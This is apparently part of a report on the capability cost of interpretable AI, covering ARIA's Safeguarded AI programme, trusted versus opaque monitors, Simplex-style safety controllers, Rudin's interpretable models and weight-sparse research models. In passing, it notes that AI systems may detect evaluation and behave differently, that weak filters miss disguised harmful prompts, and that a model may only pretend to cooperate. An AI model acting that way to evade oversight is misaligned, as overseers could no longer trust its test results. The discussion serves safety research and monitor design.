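That progress changed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple originally directed. The programme first planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would let powerful AI act only with verified guarantees, and it set aside £18 million for a team to develop the machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the machine learning work because he expected many of the necessary capabilities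 to arrive soon anyway. The money went to open-source tools for modelling and verification.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, also lowered the programme's political expectations, writing in her May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to finish at the end of 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, in late 2026 the programme was inviting teams to build security-critical software, with machine-checked proofs, that a separate team would then attack.

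Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because verified software already has a good record there. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, formally verified components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. But larger systems took disproportionately more effort to prove correct, and ARIA hopes AI can now do that work. Ammann wants AI to search for proofs while the checker "stays small and trusted". A stronger frontier model then makes the verifier more useful without changing it. With Scientist AI, however, the guardrail has to keep up with every improvement in the agent.

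### How much weaker can a trusted monitor be?

When a monitor must judge the work itself, the acceptable capability penalty depends on how much people trust the alternative. The figures below are illustrative calculations made for this report, not measurements.

Suppose an opaque monitor catches 95% of faults when it works, but has a 10% chance of failing completely and catching none. On average it catches 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of faults. A fully reliable transparent monitor is better if it catches more than that with the same rate of false alarms. The false alarm rates must match because a monitor that blocked everything would catch every fault.

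More generally, let c be the opaque monitor's catch rate when it works and d the probability that it is unreliable. A fully reliable transparent monitor with catch rate t is better when:

t > (1 − d) × c

This rearranges to (c − t) / c < d, where the left-hand side is the transparent monitor's capability penalty as a share of the opaque monitor's catch rate. The largest acceptable penalty therefore equals people's distrust of the opaque monitor. With 10% distrust, the transparent monitor can have a catch rate up to 10% lower, or 9.5 percentage points here.

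If the transparent monitor also has a probability e of failing completely, the maximum acceptable penalty shrinks to (d − e) / (1 − e). With d at 10% and e at 4%, the penalty is about 6%, and it falls to zero once e reaches d. It also shrinks if an unreliable opaque monitor still catches some faults. If the opaque monitor catches half of them, the break-even rises from 85.5% to 90.5%.

The average share of faults caught is the right measure only for some aims. If a single missed fault would be catastrophic, the monitor should be judged by its chance of catching all of them. If operators would shut the system down after the first confirmed fault, it only needs to catch one. The table gives the catch rate a fully reliable transparent monitor needs under each aim, assuming there are five faults and a working monitor misses each one independently.

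| Distrust in the opaque monitor | Highest average share caught | Catch all five | Catch at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 60.2% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 93.0% | 36.9% |
| 25% | 71.3% | 89.7% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 82.7% | 12.9% |

At 10% distrust, a transparent monitor that catches only 37% of faults can expose a system that keeps misbehaving, but a monitor that must stop every fault needs to catch 93%. The 37% figure is optimistic for a weak monitor, because its misses may not be independent. If it can't detect a kind of fault, it will miss all five examples.

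The number d is the hardest to estimate. A high test score isn't enough to establish it, because some AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently. An opaque monitor with that ability could do well in every test and still be unreliable in use.

### A checker that cannot follow the work

A monitor that is much weaker than the system it watches may approve things it can't assess. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that a filter weaker than the model it protects can't reliably block every harmful prompt, because an attacker can disguise a harmful request so that the filter lacks the computing power to tell it from a harmless one.

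The paper also raises a problem for Bengio's proposal. If the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the agent, and probably costs about as much to run, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all. One answer is that Scientist AI only estimates probabilities and doesn't carry out tasks. But Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could turn a Scientist AI into an agent and guard it with the same methods. If that worked, the transparent system could replace the opaque one instead of mainly checking it.

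A weak checker can also refuse whatever it can't follow. This protects against disguised requests only if the checker can detect that it can't follow them, which is why Bengio and colleagues want a stricter threshold when the guardrail's estimate is uncertain. The capability penalty then takes the form of refusals instead of missed faults. A checker that can follow 80% of an agent's work would leave the other 20% for people to review or abandon.

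Verification avoids much of the problem because the opaque system has to supply a proof that the small verifier can check. A more capable system has no advantage over a correct proof checker, though it could still exploit a gap in the specification. The method doesn't help where nobody can write down what counts as harm, and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* argues that the only way to judge some actions is to carry them out. Experiments with weak checkers and strong systems have begun to measure how quickly monitoring fails as the capability gap widens.

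### Delays and refusals

Checking also slows the system down, so an opaque system with a transparent checker has a capability penalty too. A guardrail that uses as much computation as the agent on every action doubles the computation needed for inference, which is a 100% tax in Leike's unit. False alarms add delays. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of safe actions, an agent has a 37% chance of completing a task of 100 actions without an interruption.

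Operators can reduce the overhead of monitoring by checking only the actions that could do serious damage. If those make up 5% of all actions, the overhead falls from 100% to about 5%. Operators can also have a simple backup controller take over when an action is blocked, so that the system keeps running. In formal verification, finding a proof takes much more work than checking it.

The penalty also depends on what the verified AI replaces or competes with. Ammann expects it to work faster than a human team could in areas where people now have to approve every step, so the checker would save time there. But the same checker is a commercial disadvantage where rivals release unchecked systems, and Leike's worry about a 10% tax applies to it as well.

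### Using both kinds of monitor

An opaque monitor may be much cheaper to build, since a developer can adapt an existing model or have one model read another's written reasoning. But developers can use both opaque and transparent monitors. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability 1/n, the probability that both fail is 1/n².

In the earlier example, the opaque monitor misses 14.5% of faults on average. Suppose a transparent monitor catches 60% of all faults and its misses are independent of the opaque monitor's. Although far too weak to replace the opaque monitor, it would catch 60% of the faults that the opaque monitor misses, raising the total caught from 85.5% to 94.2%. The pair will also produce more false alarms than either monitor alone.

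The developer could spend the same money on a second opaque monitor. If both come from the same training process, they may well be unreliable at the same time and for the same reason. The second monitor then raises the total only to 89.8%, and a transparent monitor would do better even if it caught only 30%. If the two opaque monitors' reliability were independent, the total would be 97.9%, and a transparent monitor would again need to catch 85.5% to match that. Much of a weak transparent monitor's value in a pair therefore comes from failing for different reasons than the opaque one, and a developer who can get that independence from another opaque model has less reason to pay for interpretability.

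## The case for interpretable components in narrow high-stakes roles

If a bank wants an interpretable model to approve loans, the capability penalty that matters is the gap between that model and the best opaque model for approving loans. Frontier systems may be better at writing code or translating novels, but the bank doesn't need those abilities. Some researchers would therefore accept a capability penalty in exchange for interpretability only in jobs where errors can do serious harm, and use opaque systems for other work.

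Machine learning developed in fields where a single error usually does little harm, so developers could judge a model by its average accuracy. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives the examples of handwriting recognition, image classification on the internet and online advertising. A court deciding whether to release someone on bail also needs to know whether that particular decision has a sound basis.

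### Many models that fit equally well

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that interpretable models often lose no accuracy in such jobs. Her claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables with clearly defined columns, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. When analysts prepare such data well, simple methods often predict about as accurately as neural networks.

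Her explanation is that many different models fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the lowest error:

Rashomon set = {f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε}

If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read. An analyst can then choose that model and lose at most ε in accuracy. Such a model isn't guaranteed to exist, though, and finding one can be computationally hard.

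Rudin's later paper, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), traces large Rashomon sets to noise. Data is noisy when identical inputs can lead to different outcomes. Two people with the same age and criminal record may behave differently after release, and no model can predict the difference from those facts. A very flexible model tends to fit chance patterns in noisy training data and do worse on new cases, so analysts move to simpler kinds of model. Among these simpler kinds, more models perform about equally well, and some of those are even simpler than the rest.

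One of Rudin's main examples is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors. Rudin and her collaborators developed CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a model with three rules in less than a minute. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. For both outcomes, its rates of correct and incorrect predictions were similar to those of COMPAS.

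The short list is also easier to use correctly. Rudin points out that people make typing errors when they fill in the COMPAS survey. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of surveys will contain at least one error. With three entries, about 3% will.

The comparison with COMPAS doesn't show that an interpretable model can match the best opaque one, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and people might be able to read its formula if its owner published it. Rudin also cites studies in which interpretable and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well, which is better evidence for her claim.

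Interpretability can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid from messy records, some more than a century old. When the data was held constant, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simpler models and point out problems in the data, and correcting those problems improved the predictions significantly.

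A credit-scoring competition gave a similar result. In 2018, FICO, a credit-scoring company, asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as the opaque ones.

### How well the claim holds up

Other work supports a weaker version of Rudin's claim. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Losing up to a tenth of the predictive power could still harm patients in a hospital.

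*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It describes an earlier comparison of additive models, which add up a separate score for each input, as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In the new tests, two methods consistently did best at predicting numerical quantities, but none reliably led at sorting cases into two classes. A developer who tries only one interpretable method may therefore overestimate the penalty. Methods designed to produce very sparse models took much longer to train.

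Additive models can't represent cases where the effect of one input depends on another, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that they lose performance where complicated interactions dominate.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, found that allowing pairs of inputs to interact in an additive model helped much more on one task than on another. On a diabetes dataset, it raised the score only from 0.829 to 0.831, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Plain logistic regression scored 0.825. On a bicycle-rental dataset, allowing these interactions cut the typical error from about 100 to 49.

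Koike also doubts that people can read the more accurate models, because their curves and contour maps are too irregular to check against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative adds together 15 smooth bumps, each depending on at most two inputs. Compared with the model that allows pairs, it raises the error on the bicycle data from 49 to 66 and lowers the diabetes score only slightly, to 0.824. Requiring that a person can actually check the model can therefore bring back the penalty.

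### A simple controller that only has to keep the system safe

An interpretable component that performs much worse than an opaque one can still be acceptable if it takes over only when something is about to go wrong. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed this idea as the Simplex architecture, a design for control systems such as those in aircraft. His student Tanya Crenshaw (2008) described it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

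Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* introduces the principle with the example of sorting a list. Engineers have a fast sorting program they can't verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. A simple test then checks whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

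For a million items, bubble sort needs up to about 500 billion comparisons, while a fast method needs about 20 million. This 25,000x penalty can be acceptable here because bubble sort rarely runs, provided it finishes before anyone needs the list.

Controlling a moving machine is harder, because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. A Simplex system checks only whether the machine will still be recoverable after the command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine within its safety limits from that state onward.

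The complex controller normally runs the machine. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), it can be a neural network or even a human pilot. Each time it proposes a command, a decision module works out which states the machine could reach before the next check. If the simple controller could recover from all of them, the machine carries out the command. Otherwise the simple controller takes over, and the complex one can resume once the machine is safely back within its limits. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that under this rule, a machine that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one.

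If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, and its simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared, stopping takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. The decision module runs every tenth of a second, and the complex controller might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared until the next check, which adds about 3 metres. The simple controller therefore has to take over when the car is about 43 metres from the obstacle. The simple controller doesn't need to plan a route or give a comfortable ride.

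A weak simple controller still restricts the complex one. If the simple controller could brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it would have to take over about 84 metres away, and the complex controller could use much less of the road. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching depends on how well engineers can characterise the recoverable states. If they underestimate the range of those states, the simple controller also restricts the complex one by taking over too early.

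The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal flight software is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller doesn't have to fly as efficiently.

Sha sets three conditions for relying on the simple part: faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt it, it must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the engineers have planned for. None of these requires the simple part to match the complex one's performance. It is competitive enough if it can recover in time from any state in which it might take over.

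### Opaque models where errors are cheap

Logan Riggs Smith, who researches more interpretable kinds of neural network, applies a similar division to AI as a whole. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, he contrasts writing mathematical proofs, where people can check the result and failure does little harm, with driving a car, which needs high reliability. On 28 May 2026, he proposed using general opaque models for low-stakes work, including checkable proofs and some code, and narrow interpretable models in banks, power grids and medicine.

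Developers might still use a large opaque model to create the narrow ones. They would first train the large model on a wide range of data, so that it learned to solve many problems. They would then distil one task into a smaller, interpretable model by training it to reproduce the large model's outputs. The smaller model may copy the larger one's mistakes, but people would have a better chance of finding them.

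Riggs Smith thinks a fully interpretable model could be a commercial success even if it took ten times as much computation to train, because narrow models are small. Networks for medical imaging often have only 10 to 150 million weights. His own experiments, which included several language models with about 500 million weights each, cost around $500 in computing. A tenfold increase at that scale would bring the cost to thousands of dollars, probably much less than collecting medical data and running clinical tests.

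There may also be unmet demand for interpretable components. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that opacity keeps AI out of many applications, including some in high-stakes finance. But Riggs Smith acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make a neural network fully interpretable, and he gives his own approach a 40% chance of solving the problem.

He also wants the technology to be ready before an accident creates pressure for new rules. In 1982, seven people in the United States died after taking Tylenol capsules laced with cyanide. Regulators were able to require tamper-evident packaging within about two months because manufacturers already knew how to make it. If an opaque medical system caused a similar scandal, regulators could quickly require an interpretable replacement only if one already existed.

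Rudin suggests acting before a scandal by banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

### What the extra errors cost

If the interpretable model is less accurate, the buyer has to weigh its extra errors against the faults that inspection would catch. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest x-rays that relied partly on the word "portable" printed on some images. The word identified the type of x-ray machine, so the network could fail in a hospital that used different equipment.

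Suppose an interpretable model gets an extra share δ of cases wrong. Each model has a probability q of containing a hidden fault that would cause errors in a share s of cases. Let r be the extra chance of catching that fault before use because people can read the model. If every error costs the same, c, then over N cases the interpretable model saves

N × c × (q × r × s − δ)

In an invented example, a hospital group reads 100,000 x-rays a year. The opaque model is wrong in 5% of cases and the interpretable one in 5.5%, so the interpretable model makes 500 extra errors, which cost $1 million at $2,000 each. There is also a 20% chance of a fault that would cause errors in 4% of cases, and inspecting the interpretable model adds an 80% chance of catching it. On average, this prevents 0.2 × 0.8 × 4,000 = 640 errors, which would have cost $1.28 million. The interpretable model therefore saves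 a net $280,000 on average.

High stakes alone don't favour interpretability. If the interpretable model makes more errors overall, raising the stakes makes it a worse choice, because each extra error does more harm. High stakes do favour it when it makes fewer errors but costs more to build, because each error avoided then justifies more of the development cost. They also favour it if hidden faults cause more harmful errors than usual, for instance by shutting down a whole power grid at once.

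The result also depends on how long a fault would otherwise go unnoticed. The table shows the largest acceptable increase in the error rate, in percentage points, from using the interpretable model for a year, with the other figures unchanged.

| Chance of a hidden fault | Unnoticed for 12 months | 3 months | 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

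If doctors would notice the fault within three months, the interpretable model's 0.5-point penalty is too large to justify, even if there is a 50% chance that the fault exists. Interpretability is therefore more valuable where outcomes take years to appear, as in lending, than where they appear within days.

The x-ray case also shows why r may be small. The researchers found the problem in their own opaque network, and Rudin accepts that a good explanation of that network would have revealed it. An interpretable model should get credit only for faults that testing and later explanation would miss.

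### Where the argument is weaker

Rudin's argument from noise doesn't apply well to images and language. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so there is much less noise to limit what a complex model can learn. She acknowledges that enormous neural networks dominate both fields. Medical images may fall in between, since the image is clear but doctors can disagree about the diagnosis.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, is more optimistic. It argues that because interpretable models can solve even the hardest computer vision benchmarks, there is no reason to expect an interpretable robotic surgeon to be worse than an opaque one. That is a large step, because classifying images is only part of surgery. A robot operating alone would also have to respond to unexpected bleeding and understand what the rest of the team was saying.

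Many high-stakes jobs are hard to separate from general competence in this way. A CORELS model works because someone has already reduced a defendant's history to a few columns in a table. A doctor diagnosing a patient from a conversation, a scan and old notes has no such table. The best opaque model for that job may be a frontier system, in which case a narrow interpretable model has to meet something close to the parity standard. The boundary between jobs that can be separated and those that can't also moves as general models improve, which is why ARIA dropped its specialised machine-learning work.

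Interpretable vision models also tend to be only partly readable. Rudin's collaborators add a prototype layer to the end of an ordinary image network. To identify a bird, the layer compares parts of the picture with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adds up the similarities. These networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they are built from. A reader can see which parts matched, but not how the earlier layers came to produce similar representations of them. Steerling-8B's concept module has the same limitation.

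A safety controller can also fail because it depends on an opaque component. The original Simplex design protects a machine only from faults in its complex controller. If the decision module gets obstacle positions from an opaque vision network, and the network misses a pedestrian, the verified controller may never apply the brakes.

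## The case for interpretable models as objects of study

An interpretable model can be useful even if nobody deploys it. Researchers could train one, work out how it performs its tasks and apply what they learn to other systems, much as biologists study fruit flies to learn about other animals. Because a research model doesn't need to keep customers or match an opaque agent's performance, it only has to be capable enough to show the behaviour researchers want to understand.

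An interpretable model built for research therefore needs an absolute level of capability, high enough to show the behaviour being studied. A model that can't keep track of what a person believes is no use for studying how models deceive people, however easy it is to interpret. Once a model shows the behaviour, researchers can study it even if frontier models are years ahead.

The cost of training a model to a fixed capability threshold also falls every year, by about 4.5x if software efficiency improves 3x and chip performance per dollar improves 49%, as Epoch AI estimates. At that rate, an interpretable model with a 100x penalty will cost in about three years what an ordinary model of equal ability costs today. With a 1,000x penalty, the wait is a little over four and a half years. Waiting doesn't help a developer who needs to match the frontier, because frontier developers benefit from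 the same savings.

### An interpretable GPT-3

Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models to ever reach frontier capability. They propose a series of "interpretable model organisms" up to the level of GPT-3 (2020). They think transformers of all sizes, sparse or dense, may learn the same small patterns of connections, which they call circuit motifs. If so, researchers could catalogue the motifs in a model organism and then know what to look for in a frontier model.

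When he and his colleagues announced the work, Leo Gao said he expected the method to matter mainly by producing a fully interpretable model of moderate size. He thought that fully understanding even a GPT-3-level model could contribute dramatically to a general theory of cognition. A later note from the project, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls having to train new models a "downside" that the researchers accept because it makes the circuits clean.

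In an online discussion, a participant who was probably Gao (he called the work "our recent paper") wrote that a model 100x behind the frontier would still be "super valuable for developing a theory of intelligence". He compared it to aliens giving us an interpretable GPT-4, or even GPT-3, without explaining how to build or enlarge one. That model would be valuable even though the method for making it was useless. He also thought the measured penalty of 100x to 1,000x was pessimistic, because the team had focused on getting the method to work at all.

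*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, compares this kind of understanding to using a debugger. Printing a few values while a program runs gives a programmer a partial and sometimes misleading picture of a fault, while a debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Similarly, two models may behave identically in tests although one is only pretending to cooperate, and researchers could tell which by examining their internal workings. The author also expects an interpretable GPT-1 to teach researchers a lot about building an interpretable GPT-2, so the first research models could be worthwhile even if they are well below GPT-3's level.

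Another participant in the online discussion hoped that interpreting GPT-3 or GPT-4 might make it obvious how to train far more powerful models with less compute, by building in parts of their structure directly. For example, developers might separate a model's knowledge of the world from its planning and its goals, which would also make it easier to control.

The participant who was probably Gao doubted this. He expected the same effort to improve efficiency far more if researchers put it into ordinary capabilities work. He thought efficient training depends on a different level of understanding from the one that explains how a model will behave in new situations. If he is right, research models won't improve training efficiency enough to justify building them, so their value depends on what they contribute to theory and safety. They would also be less likely to speed up the development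 of dangerous systems.

### What research can afford

Leike allows an alignment tax of 10x or even 100x for AI systems that do alignment research. Much of his reasoning in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* also applies to models that people study, because neither kind of system has to compete in a market.

In one case, each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work, which would cost 1% of the new system's budget without the tax. A 1,000% tax raises that to 11%, which is still affordable. If the tax made the work cost 100 times as much, it would take as much money as the new system itself. To keep the work at 10% of the budget at that multiple, its untaxed cost could be only 0.1%.

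In the other case, people only have to discover once how to align systems of any capability. They can afford this if they can raise the total cost in time. Suppose they could raise $1 billion and the work would cost $5 million without the penalty. A 100x penalty would bring the cost to $500 million, which they could pay, but a 1,000x penalty would bring it to $5 billion. Leike suggests his allowance of 10x to 100x after describing this case, and says it depends on "how the numbers shake out".

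A single interpretable GPT-3 would resemble the one-off discovery if its lessons applied to all later systems. If they didn't, researchers would need a new research model for each generation, and Leike's warning about compounding taxes would apply. Suppose an ordinary model as capable as the research model needs 1/G of the frontier's effective compute. If the interpretable version needs m times as much compute as the ordinary one, it needs m/G of the compute for a frontier training run. When m is 100 and G is 1,000, that share is 10%. The share rises if m grows between generations while G stays the same.

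Researchers with a fixed budget can accept a longer lag instead. The table shows how many months behind the frontier a research model would be, assuming frontier effective compute grows 15x a year.

| Research model's share of a frontier training budget | 10x multiplier | 100x | 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 20 | 31 |
| 10% | 20 | 31 | 41 |
| 1% | 31 | 41 | 51 |

Even with 1% of a frontier budget and a 1,000x multiplier, the lag is a little over four years. GPT-3 is six years old, so on these assumptions a frontier developer could afford to study a model more capable than that.

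### What an interpretable GPT-3 would cost to train

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token of text. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Gao and colleagues report a 100x to 1,000x compute penalty for weight-sparse models, so one as capable as GPT-3 would take 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On these estimates, an interpretable GPT-3 would need roughly 1.5 to 15 times as much compute as GPT-4.

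That calculation starts from 2020 methods, but an ordinary model as capable as GPT-3 now takes much less compute. The next table applies six years of improvement at some of the rates discussed earlier.

| Annual gain in software efficiency | Ordinary model (FLOP) | Weight-sparse model at 100x | At 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2x | 5 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^24 |
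| 3x | 4 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^23 |
| 6x | 6 × 10^18 | 6 × 10^20 | 6 × 10^21 |

At 3x a year, the interpretable model would need between about a seventh of GPT-3's original compute and slightly more than all of it. The 6x row is hard to believe over so long a period, because it implies that a single H100, a widely used AI chip, could train an ordinary GPT-3-level model in under five hours while running at 40% of its peak speed.

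The savings also shrink if weight-sparse models can't use every improvement made for dense ones. Six years at 3x a year is a gain of about 730x. If only half of the doublings in that gain carried over, the gain would be 27x, and the weight-sparse model would take 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP.

At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of peak speed, the estimated cost is about $40 million to $400 million without software gains, and about $60,000 to $600,000 with the full gain at 3x a year. Both ranges are probably too low, because choosing which weights to keep takes up a significant part of the current method's running time, and a real project would include many failed runs.

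The multiplier is also uncertain at this size. Gao and colleagues measured it on small models trained only on Python code, with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. A GPT-3-level model would also have to handle ordinary language, and nobody has measured the penalty for that near GPT-3's scale.

### Reading the finished model

Scale may be a bigger obstacle than money. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a year later, still describes this as challenging. GPT-3 has thousands of times more weights. An equally capable sparse model might need fewer than GPT-3, but the method would still have to work at a much larger scale.

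Researchers would then have to study the model. Gao and colleagues picked three circuits because they looked simple, and spent roughly a researcher-day interpreting each by hand. At that rate, 10,000 behaviours would take one person about 45 working years. Finding the circuits also takes computation, and the team ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task. The team expects AI systems may have to do much of the interpretation.

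In a comment on Gao and colleagues' announcement, Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. Those circuits matter most for safety, but the demonstrations so far cover much simpler behaviour.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that full understanding is impossible in principle, because an AI system learns more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. The commenter still supported the research. A theory of how models work could be useful without covering every detail, but a partial account is a weaker basis for claiming that a model has no dangerous behaviour.

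A small, readable circuit can also misrepresent the model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) reproduced the finding that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then tested whether those circuits reflected what the models were doing. He gave the pruning method a nonsense task: following a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

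Drori also pruned a model using sentences that mentioned one man and one woman, where the task was to choose the pronoun for the first person. He then tested the pruned circuits on sentences where both people had the same gender. The full model chose correctly 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost never did, because they relied on a shortcut that the full model could not have been using. Drori concluded that the pruning method is flawed and that his results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training itself is promising. But researchers who used this method to study a GPT-3-level model could form a clear but mistaken theory of it.

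### Bridges between sparse and dense models

Gao and colleagues connect a research model directly to an ordinary one. They train a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense model and link the two with bridges, which translate between their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. There is a bridge before each attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and before each step that processes positions separately.

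Each bridge has an encoder, f, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, g, which converts them back. If h_d and h_s are the two models' activations at the same point, training pushes the bridge towards:

f(h_d) ≈ h_s and g(h_s) ≈ h_d

Even if the encoder translates activations accurately, the sparse model might use them quite differently from the dense model, so the researchers also train on hybrid runs. In some, the dense model processes the text up to some point, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes the calculation. Others start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one. In both cases, training pushes the final predictions towards those the dense model would have made alone. A four-layer model has eight steps, so there are 2^8 = 256 ways to combine the two models, but the researchers train only on runs that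 switch models once.

The bridge then lets them carry a change from the sparse model to the dense one. They choose a channel, a single number in the sparse model's activations, whose meaning they think they understand. They measure its value on the current text, a_current, and on a contrasting text, a_target. The change they make to the dense model is:

s × (a_target − a_current) × g_c

Here g_c is the channel's part of the decoder, adjusted for differences in scale between the models, and s, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the change.

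In the first demonstration, the channel indicated whether a Python string had opened with a single or double quotation mark. The researchers gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark and moved the channel towards its value for a single one. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark.

The second demonstration used a channel that was strongly negative on lines that begin with words such as "if" or "while" and so should end in a colon. The text ended in "return True", after which Python needs a new line. When the researchers moved the channel towards its value for "while True", the dense model became more likely to produce a colon, though the effect was weaker than in the first demonstration. They describe the weaker effect as consistent with having edited only part of the dense model's representation.

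Both demonstrations used the same four-layer dense model on tasks with two possible answers, and the researchers chose each channel by hand. The results show the dense model responds to the translated change in the expected direction, but the dense model could normally compute the answer differently from the sparse model, or use other information as well.

Bridges don't remove the capability penalty, because a sparse model that matched everything a frontier model does would take far too much compute. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. That model could contribute to a safety case without explaining the rest of the frontier model. Someone would first have to collect text that brings out the behaviour, which is difficult if the frontier model hides it.

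### Do the findings transfer?

The most serious objection to research models is that researchers may learn how an unusual kind of network works but little about the dense systems people use. The best evidence against this objection comes from a bracket-counting circuit in one of Gao and colleagues' models, which had to close a Python list with either one bracket or two. The circuit detected opening brackets and averaged that signal over all the preceding text. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 200 give only 0.01.

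The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long enough nested list for a flat one. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Studying the sparse model's circuit had revealed a weakness in dense models without anyone having to reverse-engineer them. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models have trouble predicting the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is weaker evidence, since some tokens are probably hard to predict by any method.

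*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to make an existing model's attention sparse through further training, and reports a less encouraging comparison. On two simple tasks, the connections that mattered in the sparse version of GPT-2 had limited overlap with those in the original, though reliably more than chance. The method is meant to reorganise the computation, so its developers expected differences. But the sparse version started out as the original model, so a research model trained from scratch could differ even more.

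None of this evidence comes from frontier models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) notes that its findings do not guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems. Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". In that case, a list of motifs from a GPT-3-level model would explain only the simpler parts of a frontier model. Findings from a research model also cannot transfer to behaviour that appears only above that model's capability level, so an absolute threshold has to be set separately for each question.

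Methods developed on sparse models may transfer to dense ones even where particular circuits don't. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses weight-sparse models as a testbed for describing what single weights do. Its automated method found readable descriptions for up to 20 to 30% of the nonzero weights with a large effect on predictions, compared with 0 to 3% in dense models. Researchers can develop such methods on sparse models now, but to use them on a dense model they would first need a way to divide it into similarly readable parts.

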